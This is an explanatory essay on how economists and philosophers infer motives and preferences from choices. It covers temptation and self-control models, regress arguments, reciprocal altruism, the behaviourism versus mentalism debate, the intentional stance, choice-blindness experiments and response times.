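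The regress is much less of a problem if we only want to explain what Lena does. She probably has a view about her craving, and she may have a view about that view. She almost certainly has no seventh-order preference, so our explanation doesn't need to include one.

Her smoking can't reveal that she wishes she didn't want to smoke, so we need another choice that would. If we offered her a pill that removed the craving, she would take it, since 8 is more than 4, whereas Frankfurt's indifferent addict wouldn't bother. But she may take the pill only because smoking makes her cough, and not because she objects to the craving itself. We could offer her the pill in a world where cigarettes were harmless and free. If she still took it, she might be worried about the smell on her clothes, and we would again have to look for another desire behind her desire to lose the craving.

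The conditions that people attach to a choice can help reveal their higher-order preferences. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving feels like, but doesn't want to take the drug. If someone offered him a pill that produced the craving for one evening, he might take it only after a colleague had locked the medicine cupboard. Taking the pill without that precaution would suggest that he wanted to become an addict. Sen thought that economists overestimated how hard it is to learn about people by talking to them and underestimated how hard it is to learn from what they do. This seems right for higher-order preferences, since asking the doctor what he wants would be much easier than inferring it from his choices.

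### Choosing a restaurant

Economists who want to rely on choices have found a cleverer way to detect inner conflict. They watch people choose between menus before choosing from one. David Kreps pioneered this approach in the late 1970s. A diner who doesn't yet know what she will feel like eating may prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only one of them. Her choice of restaurant reveals a desire for flexibility that her order couldn't.

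Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, applied the idea to temptation. Suppose Carla is on a diet. She gives each dish $d$ a value $u(d)$, which is how good a choice she thinks it would be, and it also has a pull on her, $v(d)$. At the table she orders whatever has the highest total, $u+v$. If she resists a more tempting dish, this takes self-control, and the cost of that is the difference between the two dishes' pulls. A menu $x$ is therefore worth

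$$W(x)=\max_{d\in x}\,[u(d)+v(d)]-\max_{d\in x}\,v(d)$$

Let $u$ be 6 for salad and 2 for a burger. The salad has no pull, and the burger's pull is either 3 or 5.

| Restaurant serves | If the burger's pull is 3 | If the burger's pull is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only salad | 6 | 6 |
| Salad and burgers | 6 − 3 = 3 (she orders salad) | 7 − 5 = 2 (she orders a burger) |
| Only burgers | 5 − 3 = 2 | 7 − 5 = 2 |

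In both columns, Carla prefers the restaurant that serves only salad to the one that serves both, even when she knows that she would resist the burger. Someone who simply liked burgers would have no reason to avoid them. Spiegler, in *Comments on "Behavioral" Decision Theory* (2011), points out that we couldn't learn this from what Carla orders, because at the table she behaves just like a person with utility function $u+v$ and no inner conflict. Her choices between restaurants also distinguish her from Kreps's diner, because in Carla's model the restaurant with both dishes never ranks above both of the others.

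All of this assumes that burgers don't tempt Carla while she is choosing the restaurant. Spiegler objects to such assumptions in general. If a psychological force affects choices between menus as well as choices from them, we naturally look to choices between menus of menus. But the force will probably affect those choices too, so we look to the next level, and so on.

*Temptation and Revealed Preference* (Noor, 2010) studies what happens when menus themselves are tempting. Suppose Carla is hungry and is choosing between the Green, which serves only salad, and the Grill, which serves salad and burgers. She thinks she ought to go to the Green, but she goes to the Grill because it has burgers. If we used Gul and Pesendorfer's test, we would conclude that burgers don't tempt her, and perhaps even that she thinks they are the better choice. Watching her choose between a street with only the Green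 and a street with both restaurants wouldn't solve the problem, because the second street tempts her too, since it leads to the Grill. A choice between districts would have the same problem, and we have no reason to think any later level would be free of it.

Spiegler doesn't think this defeats the original model of temptation. A new credit card tempts him much less, he says, than an expensive gadget he sees while walking around a shopping mall with the card in his pocket. If temptation is strong only when its object is close, someone who chooses a restaurant well before dinner may be free of it.

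Noor turns this idea into a method that also works when menus do tempt. We don't climb to ever more complicated menus. We watch the same choice at greater and greater distances in time and see which ranking Carla approaches. In a simplified version of one case of Noor's model, and leaving out discounting that affects both restaurants equally, a restaurant with menu $x$ that she is booking for $t$ days ahead is worth

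$$W(x)+g^t\max_{d\in x}v(d)$$

where $g$ is less than 1, so that the temptation fades faster than the restaurant's other value. If $g$ is 0.9 and the burger's pull is 5, she compares the following values.

| Days ahead | The Green | The Grill | She books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.50 | The Grill |
| 2 | 6 | 6.05 | The Grill |
| 3 | 6 | 5.65 | The Green |
| 10 | 6 | 3.74 | The Green |
| As the delay grows without limit | 6 | 2 | The Green |

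We conclude that she thinks the Green is the better choice but that burgers tempt her away from it. The series never ends, but it converges because each extra day weakens the temptation that was hiding her opinion.

Noor acknowledges that the method needs a stationary setting, in which Carla doesn't expect her preferences to change. If she plans to finish her diet in June, her booking for July is evidence of what she wants after the diet, not of her view of burgers now. The method also treats her distant view as her judgement of what she should do, which is plausible for burgers and cigarettes. But someone who plans to give birth without anaesthetic may be underestimating the pain because it is still far off, and the pain may be a good reason to change her mind rather than a temptation.

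Noor's approach lets us test whether Carla foresees what she will do. Suppose that from a distance she prefers a restaurant that serves only salad to one that serves only burgers. She should then prefer the Grill to the burger-only restaurant if she expects to resist the burger at the Grill (3 against 2 in the first column of the earlier table), and be indifferent between them if she expects to give in (the second column). So if she keeps paying extra to book the Grill instead of the burger-only restaurant but orders the burger every time, she is failing to foresee what she will order.

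Spiegler thinks the regress is more serious when the force doesn't weaken from one level to the next. Someone who finds it hard to compare dishes might prefer restaurants with short menus. But to compare two restaurants she has to consider what each serves, which is harder than choosing a dish, so the difficulty is greater at the higher level. Similarly, a person who can't decide between two dishes may be unable to decide whether she wants a deadline for deciding.

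Spiegler makes the same criticism of a model of regret by Todd Sarver. In that model, someone who orders fish when she could have had steak may regret it later, but someone who chose a fish restaurant over a steak restaurant doesn't regret that choice. Spiegler doubts this, since a person who feels responsible for missing the steak can blame herself for choosing the restaurant as easily as for ordering the fish. Sarver replies that we can separate the regret that comes from different stages, and that his model covers only regret over choices from menus. This is reasonable if the regret comes from seeing someone else's steak arrive, but not if it comes from having made the decision.

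Spiegler would look for regret in a person's reluctance to choose for herself. If she refuses to choose between fish and steak but is happy to let a friend choose for her, she may be trying to avoid responsibility. We can see this without menus of menus, but we have to give up the assumption that she has a complete ranking of her options, and with it the utility function that the method was meant to preserve.

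Climbing a level can also destroy the evidence. Suppose a shopper prefers one phone contract when the prices are per day and another when they are per year, though the contracts are the same. If we asked her to choose between a shop that quotes both prices per day and one that quotes both per year, she would see all four prices together and notice that only the units differ, and her preference would stop depending on them.

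### Deciding how to decide

A diner who takes the first restaurant she comes to may not care what she eats, or she may think that comparing restaurants isn't worth the trouble. To infer her motive, we have to consider the time and effort that thinking takes. Leonard Savage saw that the standard theory ignores this effort. Under the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must work out the digit, even if doing so would cost more than she could win.

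Deciding how much to think is also a decision, and often a difficult one, so we can't repair the theory just by assuming that people think only as much as is worthwhile. If the diner can't find the best restaurant because her time and intelligence are limited, we can't just assume that she finds the best way of looking for one. If we say that she chose her way of looking as well as she could, given the time and effort it took to choose, we can ask how she made that choice.

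Mongin gives the example of a firm that employs programmers to work out how much to produce. Say the firm is a bakery that should bake 100 loaves when wages are low and 60 when they are high. The programmers could write this as a rule, but suppose that a rule costs more to carry out when it has more possible answers. When wages are low, the bakery would do better with the rule "always bake 100", which gives the same bread for less programming. When wages are high, it would do better with "always bake 60". But choosing between these two rules according to the wage requires another rule with two possible answers. It is cheaper to replace that rule with one that always gives the same answer, but the bakery then has to choose which one according to the wage. Mongin proves that, under this assumption about costs, the regress never settles unless the bakery should bake the same number of loaves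 at every wage.

This is a vicious regress by Mongin's definition, but it needn't worry an outside observer. At every level, the bakery bakes 100 loaves when wages are low and 60 when they are high, and only the rule changes. In other cases, the cost of thinking does change what people do. If working out the exact number of loaves costs 50 dollars and would raise profits by only 30, a bakery that takes this into account will guess. An observer who overlooked the 50 dollars would conclude that the bakery didn't care much about profit.

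Mongin argues against the claim that it is always rational to choose what is best. He calls the use of a principle *reflectively coherent* if we reach the same conclusion when we also apply the principle to how we are using it. The bakery's way of maximising profit fails this test. Replying that people think through only a few levels doesn't help, he argues, because a theorist who says that people optimise up to the fifth level and no further isn't really saying that they optimise. Some principles do better than others. For example, a bakery could optimise twice and then stick to whatever rule it had reached. This routine settles by design, although it may be a bad routine.

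He admits this is an argument, not an impossibility theorem. The result depends on how costs behave at the higher levels, and would be different if, for example, the wage didn't affect costs at every level. Letting people stop at a routine also makes their motives harder to infer. We have to know which routine they follow before we can say what their choices show, just as we had to know that Iris forgets her umbrella on Mondays because she is in a hurry.

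In *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), Lipman tries to stop the regress while keeping the idea that people choose what seems best to them. Suppose option A pays Viktor 100 dollars, while option B pays him nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 dollars if it isn't. He can see the number, so in a sense he already has all the information he needs, but he can't tell at a glance whether it is prime. Lipman models the answer as an unknown state of the world, even though one of the two answers is mathematically impossible.

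Suppose Viktor's gut feeling is that the number has a 0.4 chance of being prime (all figures here are invented). Then B is worth 0.6 × 200 = 120 dollars to him. He could also test the number on a computer and pick the better option, which would bring him 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 200 = 160 dollars on average, minus the cost of the test. He thinks the test is equally likely to cost 10 or 90 dollars, so testing is worth 160 − 50 = 110 dollars, and he would rather pick B. But for 5 dollars he can buy a manual that lists the cost of the test. He would then run the test if it costs 10 dollars and pick B if it costs 90. Buying the manual is therefore worth (150 + 120)/2 − 5 = 130 dollars.

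| Options we include | Viktor's best option | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Pick B | 120 |
| A, B and running the test | Pick B | 120 |
| All of these and buying the manual | Buy the manual | 130 |

If we had stopped at either of the first two rows, we would have got his behaviour wrong. We may not be able to stop at the third either, because he may be unsure whether the manual is accurate and have ways of checking it.

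Lipman asks whether there is a complete list of options, one that already includes every way Viktor could investigate the options on it. Such a list would be a *fixed point*, because adding the ways to investigate its options would add nothing new. He proves that one always exists, given a very generous limit on how much a single computation can reveal. Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on isn't enough in general, because doing a calculation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on up is a new option that doesn't belong to any of those levels. But mathematicians can continue a sequence beyond all the ordinary numbers, and if we continue this one far enough, we reach a complete list.

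Only the theorist has to work up through the regress. Viktor just picks whatever looks best to him from the final list. So it is consistent to say that people have limited minds and that they choose what seems best to them.

However, this doesn't tell us what Viktor wants. Lipman's proof establishes that a complete list exists but doesn't show how to write one down. It also takes Viktor's perceptions as given, so it doesn't explain why he thinks that the chance of a prime is 0.4 or that the manual is worth 5 dollars. If he takes the safe 100 dollars, he may think the number is probably prime, or he may hate gambling. This is the circle of belief and desire again, with beliefs about mathematics added to beliefs about the world.

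To defend the assumption that people choose what they think is best, Lipman asks what else could explain the behaviour of someone who sees that one action is best and does another. Carla seems to do this when she orders a burger while thinking that she should have the salad. Lipman could answer that the burger is best for her at that moment, because it has the higher total of $u$ and $v$. But if "best" just means having the highest total, and we infer the totals from her choices, then "she chose what she thought best" is true by definition, like the selfishness of Sen's consistent chooser.

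### Kindness that depends on kindness

Many responders in the ultimatum experiment seemed to reject an offer because of the motives they inferred from it. More generally, suppose people care more about those who care about them. My motives then depend on yours, which depend on mine, and so on. As Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi (2009) note, describing one person's preferences in terms of another's is therefore circular.

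Whether the circle is vicious depends on how strongly people respond to each other. Let $w_1$ be the weight that Marta gives to a dollar for Jonas, compared with a dollar for herself, and let $w_2$ be the weight that Jonas gives to a dollar for Marta. Each has a basic level of kindness, $a_1$ or $a_2$, and adds to it a fraction $\lambda$ of the other's weight:

$$w_1=a_1+\lambda w_2,\qquad w_2=a_2+\lambda w_1$$

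Suppose $a_1$ is 0.4, $a_2$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. We start from their basic kindness and let each respond to the other repeatedly.

| Round | Marta's weight on Jonas | Jonas's weight on Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The weights settle because a change in one person's weight changes the other's by only half as much. If $\lambda$ were 1, Marta's weight would have to be 0.4 more than Jonas's, and Jonas's would have to be 0.1 more than Marta's. This is impossible, so their affection would grow without limit.

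Even when the weights settle, we can't tell from them how much of Marta's kindness is a response to Jonas. We would see the same weights if her basic kindness were 0.6, his were 0.4, and neither responded to the other at all. To find out, we would have to see Marta with other people.

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, cuts the circle after one step. In his model, Marta responds to what she believes about Jonas's basic kindness, and not to how much he cares about her in particular. The weight she gives to his money is

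$$\frac{a_1+\lambda a_2}{1+\lambda}$$

where each $a$ is between −1 and 1, and a negative $a$ means that the person is spiteful. With the same numbers as before, her weight on Jonas is 0.45/1.5 = 0.3. There is nothing further to calculate, because $a_2$ doesn't depend on Marta.

For example, suppose a responder gets an offer of 2 points, with 8 for the proposer. Her $a$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the weight she gives to his points is a third of what she believes his $a$ to be. Half of all proposers are kind, with an $a$ of 0.3, and half are spiteful, with an $a$ of −0.9 (the numbers are invented).

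| | What she believes his $a$ to be | Her weight on his points | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had no choice | −0.3 on average | −0.1 | 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 |
| He turned down 5/5, and she thinks only spiteful proposers do | −0.9 | −0.3 | 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 |

Rejecting is worth 0, so she accepts in the first case and rejects in the second. The money, her basic kindness and her $\lambda$ are the same in both cases, and only her belief about him has changed. The model can therefore explain why more people rejected 8/2 when the proposer could have offered 5/5. Models based only on who gets how much couldn't explain this. Levine estimated how common altruism and spite are from the results of other ultimatum experiments and from the final round of an experiment in which players take turns to claim a growing pot of money or pass it on.

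The responder was right to think that only spiteful proposers would offer 8/2, but she shouldn't conclude that those who offer 5/5 are generous. If the proposers assume her $a$ is 0, the kind one weights her points by 0.2 and the spiteful one by −0.6. Suppose both expect responders to reject 8/2 40% of the time and never to reject 5/5.

| Proposer | Value of offering 5/5 | Value of offering 8/2 |
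|---|---|---|
| Kind | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0.6 × (8 + 0.4) = 5.04 |
| Spiteful | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.6 × (8 − 1.2) = 4.08 |

The kind proposer offers 5/5 only because he fears she will reject 8/2. If he were sure she would accept 8/2, he would offer it, because it would be worth 8.4 to him.

Levine gets his simple answer by assuming that people are equally kind or spiteful to everybody, apart from their response to the other person's character. If Marta is kind to most people but has quarrelled with Jonas and treats him badly, the formula implies that he should still be nice to her because her $a$ is high. Most people in his position would care more about how she treats them. In the model, responders who reject 8/2 when the proposer had no choice do so out of spite, but a dislike of inequality would explain these rejections equally well. We could distinguish the two explanations by letting responders pay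 to take points away from someone who has fewer than they do. Spiteful people might do it, but people who only dislike inequality wouldn't.

In *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2016) keep the mutual dependence and describe everyone's type at the same time. A *behavioural type* consists of a person's observable characteristics and her personality. We can think of her personality as a rule for how her preferences depend on the type of the person she is dealing with. The following invented example shows whom each of three types wants to share with.

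| | With a Giver | With a Matcher | With a Taker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Giver | Shares | Shares | Shares |
| A Matcher | Shares | Shares | Keeps |
| A Taker | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

We can define the types in steps to avoid circularity in the middle row, which mentions Matchers in saying what a Matcher is. Givers share with everyone and Takers share with no one, so we can define them without mentioning any other type. We then define Matchers as people who share with Givers but not with Takers. With all three types defined, we can say what two Matchers do when they meet.

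We still have to observe what two Matchers do with each other. If we knew only that a Matcher shares with anyone who would share with her, we couldn't predict this, because each one's choice would depend on the other's. In the table they share, but a table in which they didn't would be just as consistent.

Sometimes the steps can't begin. Suppose there are only two types, Reds and Blues, who look exactly alike, and each shares only with its own type. If we swapped the two names, everything we had said about them would still be true, so we haven't said how a Red differs from a Blue. If Reds wore red hats, we could start from the hats. Gul and Pesendorfer construct a standard collection of types and give a condition for when another collection is equivalent to part of it. Bergemann and colleagues build a similar collection, modeled on an earlier one by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir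 for people's beliefs about each other's beliefs. These constructions allow infinitely many levels, but we can treat the whole series of levels as a single type.

Gul and Pesendorfer also use their framework to distinguish true generosity from strategic generosity, which is meant to get something back. In the table, a Taker never wants to share. But if he will meet the same Matcher every week, he may share at first so that she takes him for a Giver and shares with him. We could hope to expose him at their last meeting, if he knows it is the last, because he then has nothing more to gain. To fill in the rest of the table, we would have to watch each person with several partners whose types we already knew, but in most experiments the partners are anonymous.

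## Whether a motive is anything more than a pattern of choice

Suppose we watched everyone in every situation, with every kind of partner, until we knew everything they would ever choose. Two donors might still give for different reasons, even if they always made the same choices. Some economists think economics should then treat the two as the same, because a preference is only a summary of choices. This view is called *behaviourism* about preferences. *Mentalism* is the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind, and that economists use them to explain choices much as physicists use electrons to explain laboratory observations.

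### Preferences as summaries

Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from choices because he wanted to rid economics of anything unobservable. In the same spirit, Gul and Pesendorfer wrote a 2008 essay defending what they called "mindless economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in that essay. The first is that only choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory. The second is that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. The third is that a theory should represent choices, ideally by describing the agent as maximising something.

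These same economists modelled Carla's struggle with the burger, but by their second claim, "burgers tempt Carla" only means that she makes certain bookings and orders. Someone might say instead that she feels guilty about ordering salad in front of a cook who is proud of his burgers. If that explanation predicted all the same bookings and orders, it would be the same theory in different words.

Hardly anyone thinks that utility has one true scale, because its zero point and unit are arbitrary. A behaviourist likewise sees no real difference between sympathy and vanity if they never lead to different choices. But the three donors who each gave 600 dollars would respond differently if the government abolished the tax deduction, so a behaviourist can count their motives as different and can use most of the methods we have looked at for distinguishing motives.

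Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, defends a more modest position. He thinks that people's everyday preferences are more than patterns of choice, but he takes the statement "Eve prefers lobster to steak" in an economist's model as shorthand for a claim about what she would choose from various menus. Using this shorthand doesn't imply that preferences are patterns of choice, just as drawing a motorway as a blue line on a map doesn't imply that motorways are blue lines.

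Clarke also rejects the claim that only choices count as evidence. He imagines researchers who find that a man called Conor, offered two bundles of $x$ cans of Coke and $y$ cans of Pepsi, always takes the one with the higher value of

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\ln x + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln y$$

Other people fit the same formula with different weights. Rose puts a weight of 1/4 on Coke and 3/4 on Pepsi. If the choice is between nine Cokes plus one Pepsi and four cans of each, Conor takes the first bundle (1.46 against 1.39) and Rose takes the second (1.39 against 0.55). Measuring each person's weight takes a year of choices. Suppose the researchers find that they can predict it from how the skin's electrical conductance changes when the person drinks a Coke. They can then test a thousand people without recording a year of choices for each. Their evidence now comes from skin measurements, but their model still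 describes only choices.

If a psychologist objected that people seldom choose the drink they most desire, the researchers could reply that their model was never about desire. Clarke wants economists to have this reply because a model can be right about choices and wrong about the mind. He describes a man called Adam who compulsively buys kitchenware he has no use for, though he would prefer to rent films. Suppose a model exaggerates how much Adam likes kitchenware and also assumes that he always buys what he likes best. The two mistakes could cancel out, and the model could correctly predict how a tax would change his shopping. Clarke advises accepting the model as a description of Adam's choices and rejecting it as a description of his psychology. This is sensible, but it makes the model useless to someone who wants to know Adam's motives.

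Clarke also needs the everyday notion of preference to define his shorthand. He defines the shorthand by what Eve would choose in circumstances that aren't too far-fetched, meaning those in which her everyday preferences would be the same. He acknowledges that the definition therefore doesn't reduce preferences to choices.

### Why choices need beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that economists need to treat preferences as states of mind. If preferences were only patterns in people's actual choices, nobody could have preferences about things they had never had the chance to choose. Behaviourists therefore usually define preferences by what people *would* choose, but we can't observe hypothetical choices any more than states of mind. Hausman imagines giving King Charles a blue button that keeps the United States in NATO and a red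 one that takes it out. To predict which he would press, we need to know what he believes the buttons do. Similarly, Romeo took poison because he believed Juliet was dead, so his choice doesn't show that he preferred death to eloping with her.

A behaviourist could reply that economists use "preference" in a technical sense, in which Romeo did prefer death, because he chose it when eloping was possible. Hausman answers that economists may define the word however they like, but this isn't how they use it. When Donald Trump was elected president, shares in private prisons shot up, because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing the prisons. Economists explain this by saying that investors wanted higher returns and now expected to get them from prisons. But investors can choose only which shares to buy, not the return they get.

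Game theorists also need preferences between things that people can't choose. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy is deciding whether to propose to Elizabeth. To predict what he will do, we need to know how he ranks the outcomes (her acceptance best, her refusal worst) and how likely he thinks she is to accept. He can't choose whether she accepts. A behaviourist might say that he would choose her acceptance if it were up to him, but then she wouldn't be accepting him in the sense he cares about.

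The philosopher Johanna Thoma suggests that behaviourists could describe the options as the agent sees them. Romeo then chose death over life without Juliet, which matches what he wanted. Hausman replies that we would then have to know what Romeo believed before we could say what he chose. This is a serious problem for the claim that choices are the only evidence economists need, since we saw with Rosa's vouchers that we can't infer beliefs from choices without assuming something about desires. It is less serious for the view that preferences summarise choices. Clarke sets the argument aside, but someone who shares his view could say that, once we know what a person believes, her preferences are just a pattern in what she would choose.

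### Preferences as states of mind

Dietrich and List have a more general argument for mentalism:

1. Our best theories of how people make economic decisions include preferences and beliefs, or at least something that plays their role.
2. In any normal science, if our best theories can't be true unless something exists, we should provisionally accept that it exists.
3. Economics is a normal science.
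4. So we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs exist.

Particle physics was committed to the existence of the Higgs boson in this way before anyone detected it. For Dietrich and List's purposes, whatever represents the world to a person counts as a belief, and whatever motivates her actions counts as a preference. They don't conclude that economists have to study the brain, because we can know that something plays these roles without knowing what it is made of.

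They also argue that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up old pots because they want to know how people lived. An economist could therefore rely entirely on choices and still be a mentalist, just as Clarke allows other evidence for claims that are only about choices. There are four possible positions:

| | Only choices are evidence | Other evidence is allowed |
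|---|---|---|
| Preferences in economics summarise choices | Gul and Pesendorfer | Clarke |
| Preferences in economics are states of mind | Coherent, though Dietrich and List see no good reason for the restriction | Dietrich and List |

A behaviourist should question the second premise. A physicist can model a ball rolling down a slope without friction while knowing that the real slope has some. Clarke thinks that economists can use preferences in a similar way. Dietrich and List could reply that a theory can simplify people's minds and still be about them, just as a theory of a volcano can simplify the volcano. But the model of Adam describes his mind wrongly, rather than simplifying it, and still predicts his shopping. So the argument is only as strong as our reasons for thinking that economic theories are right about more than choices.

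A better argument for mentalism is that it explains why evidence other than past choices is relevant to predicting choices. The philosopher Francesco Guala imagines two neighbours who give no money towards a Christmas fair. Tony thinks that nobody else will give, and he is sorry that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. We can guess from Tony's regret that he would give if he expected others to, even if we have never seen him do so. A mentalist can say that Tony's desire for the fair explains both his regret and his willingness to give. A behaviourist of Clarke's kind could also use the regret as evidence, but would have to learn from experience that regret and giving go together.

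Behaviourists also have trouble explaining a choice by a preference. If Carla's preference for salad is just her tendency to order it, saying that she ordered it because she preferred it explains little. We do learn that her order was part of a pattern, as we learn something from hearing that the sugar dissolved because it was soluble. But we usually think that something about Carla explains the whole pattern. If a waiter brought her a burger by mistake, we wouldn't expect her to order burgers the next week, since his mistake wouldn't have changed whatever made her order salad.

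Even if two explanations of the polite dinner guest imply the same choices, Dietrich and List say that they could still differ in what they imply about her thoughts and about what she would say if she answered truthfully. They also expect that many rival explanations will turn out to predict different choices in situations nobody has looked at yet. Behaviourists can accept that those explanations differ, so the real disagreement is about explanations that imply the same choices in every situation. Here the mentalists seem to be right. If one guest is thinking about the other people at the table and another is thinking about her diet, they differ, even if they would always choose the same fruit. The comparison with utility numbers fails because people often seem to know their reasons, whereas nobody notices having a utility of 20 instead of 10.

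### Describing something as if it had goals

Daniel Dennett's view falls between behaviourism and mentalism. He thought that when we ascribe beliefs and goals to something, we take a *stance* towards it, and that this is worth doing when it helps us predict what it will do. We could try to predict where a mouse will go from the chemistry of its muscles, but it is much easier to assume that it wants the cheese and thinks the cheese is on the right. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not help us predict its motion.

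In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) developed a mathematical framework inspired by this idea. They assume that we know how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and ask which beliefs and goals we can consistently ascribe to it. An interpretation consists of an imaginary environment, which represents the system's beliefs, and a signal in that environment that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The imaginary environment can be completely different from the real one.

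A system can have several permissible interpretations. In an invented example with the same structure as one from McGregor and colleagues, Ivo has left a note for his sister. There is a 0.9 chance that she found it and went to the station, and a 0.1 chance that she missed it and is still at the office. He has time to phone one of these places. If he only wants her to get the message, he should phone the office, because if she is at the station she already has it. We can say that he thinks she is probably at the station and wants her to get the message at least once. We can also say that he is sure she is at the office and wants to reach her there. McGregor and colleagues prove that an interpretation of the second kind is always available for an ideal agent. Under this interpretation, the agent updates its beliefs in the usual way but also assumes that it hasn't succeeded yet. We might find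 out what Ivo really believes by offering him a bet on where his sister is.

But the framework is too loose, because every system has at least one permissible interpretation. If something behaves in a fixed way, we can say it believes that any other behaviour would be certain to fail. Even the falling stone would count as a rational agent that believes it must fall to succeed. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any goal fits any behaviour if we can choose how rational the agent is. Here the agent is assumed to be perfectly rational, but choosing its beliefs gives us almost as much freedom.

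McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't identify the systems for which the stance is productive, which was an important part of Dennett's idea. They suspect the answer involves limits on memory and reasoning. We can make some progress by asking which interpretations predict anything new. We have to know what the stone will do before we can work out what it believes. But if the mouse wants the cheese, we can predict that it will learn to go left when we move the cheese there. Similarly, if the donor gives out of sympathy, we can predict that she will also give to a hospital with no board in the lobby.

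Predictive success still can't rule out the anti-rational mouse that hates cheese, so anyone who thinks the mouse really wants the cheese needs another reason.

### Asking people for their reasons

If someone's choices don't reveal her motive, we can ask her, but experiments on *choice blindness* suggest that we should be careful with her answer. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes these experiments. In the original one, people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces, chose the face they found more attractive, and explained why. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the photographs before asking for the explanation. In the great majority of these trials, people didn't notice, and they explained why they had chosen a face that they had rejected. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

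The researchers found similar results with jam and tea in a supermarket. Shoppers tried two varieties, chose one, and then tried it again from a jar with a hidden compartment, which let the researchers switch the contents. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even with jams as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, they noticed fewer than half.

Someone can't have chosen a woman for her earrings if the woman wasn't wearing any. Johansson and colleagues report that people explained their real choices and the swapped ones in very similar ways, so we can't tell whether a speaker knows her motive from how fluent or detailed her explanation is. People may still usually be right about why they made their real choices. Someone who says she chose a face for its smile may have done so. People may also know more about their reasons for giving 600 dollars to a hospital than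 about their reasons for choosing between two strangers' faces.

But choice blindness also occurs with things that people care about. Shortly before the Swedish election of 2010, the researchers asked people in the street how they intended to vote, and how far they agreed with 12 statements on which the left-wing and right-wing coalitions disagreed. An experimenter secretly wrote out a second set of answers that favoured the other side, and stuck it over the first. People noticed only 20 percent of the altered answers, and they often argued for the opinions they hadn't expressed. When the experimenter added up the answers, the total put 91 percent of people on the opposite side from their intended vote. When asked again how they would vote, 10 percent switched sides and another 22 percent went from supporting one side to being undecided. About half still supported the side they had started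 with, though many of them had defended opinions that didn't fit that vote.

The swaps also affected later choices. In another version of the experiment with faces, people went through the same pairs twice. They chose the same face both times in 93 percent of cases when the experimenter hadn't swapped the photographs, but in only 56 percent when the experimenter had. People also gave higher ratings to the faces they had been led to think they had chosen, even when they later saw the faces one at a time.

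Johansson and colleagues suggest that people try to be consistent with what they believe they chose before. This is a problem for inferring motives from consistent choices, since a person may be consistent partly because she remembers her earlier choices and sticks to them. In another experiment they describe, a screen flashed nonsense words too quickly to read, and people thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations. The experimenters then revealed two destinations and marked one as the person's choice. People rated that destination more highly than they had before, although their choice could not have reflected a preference between the two.

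Behaviourists can take these experiments as a warning about relying on what people say. But the results are hard to describe without mentioning beliefs, because people's later choices changed after the experimenters changed what they believed about their earlier ones. The experiments also complicate the mentalist's view that a preference comes first and causes the choice. If the waiter who brought Carla a burger convinced her that she had asked for it, she might well order another the next week.

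### Timing a choice

We could also measure how long someone takes to choose, which doesn't require her to know her reasons. Suppose Nora chooses tea on seven mornings out of ten and coffee on the other three. We would normally conclude that she likes tea more on average. But perhaps tea is better for her by only 1 unit on the seven mornings, and coffee is better by 5 units on the other three. Then coffee is better on average, by

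$$\frac{3\times5-7\times1}{10}=0.8$$

We can't tell from her choices alone whether this is so. But if people choose faster when one option is much better than the other, Nora should hesitate before choosing tea and ask for coffee straight away.

Gul and Pesendorfer's first claim would rule out this evidence, but Clarke could accept it, because it might help us predict Nora's choices. For example, if a café offered her one drink for the whole week, she might choose coffee.

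Timing would be better evidence of how strong a preference is than of the motive behind it. Nora may choose coffee quickly because she loves the taste, because she slept badly, or out of habit, without caring much what she drinks. If Carla takes a long time to order her salad, she may be resisting the burger, or she may think the soup would be just as good. To find out which, we could take the soup off the menu and time her again.
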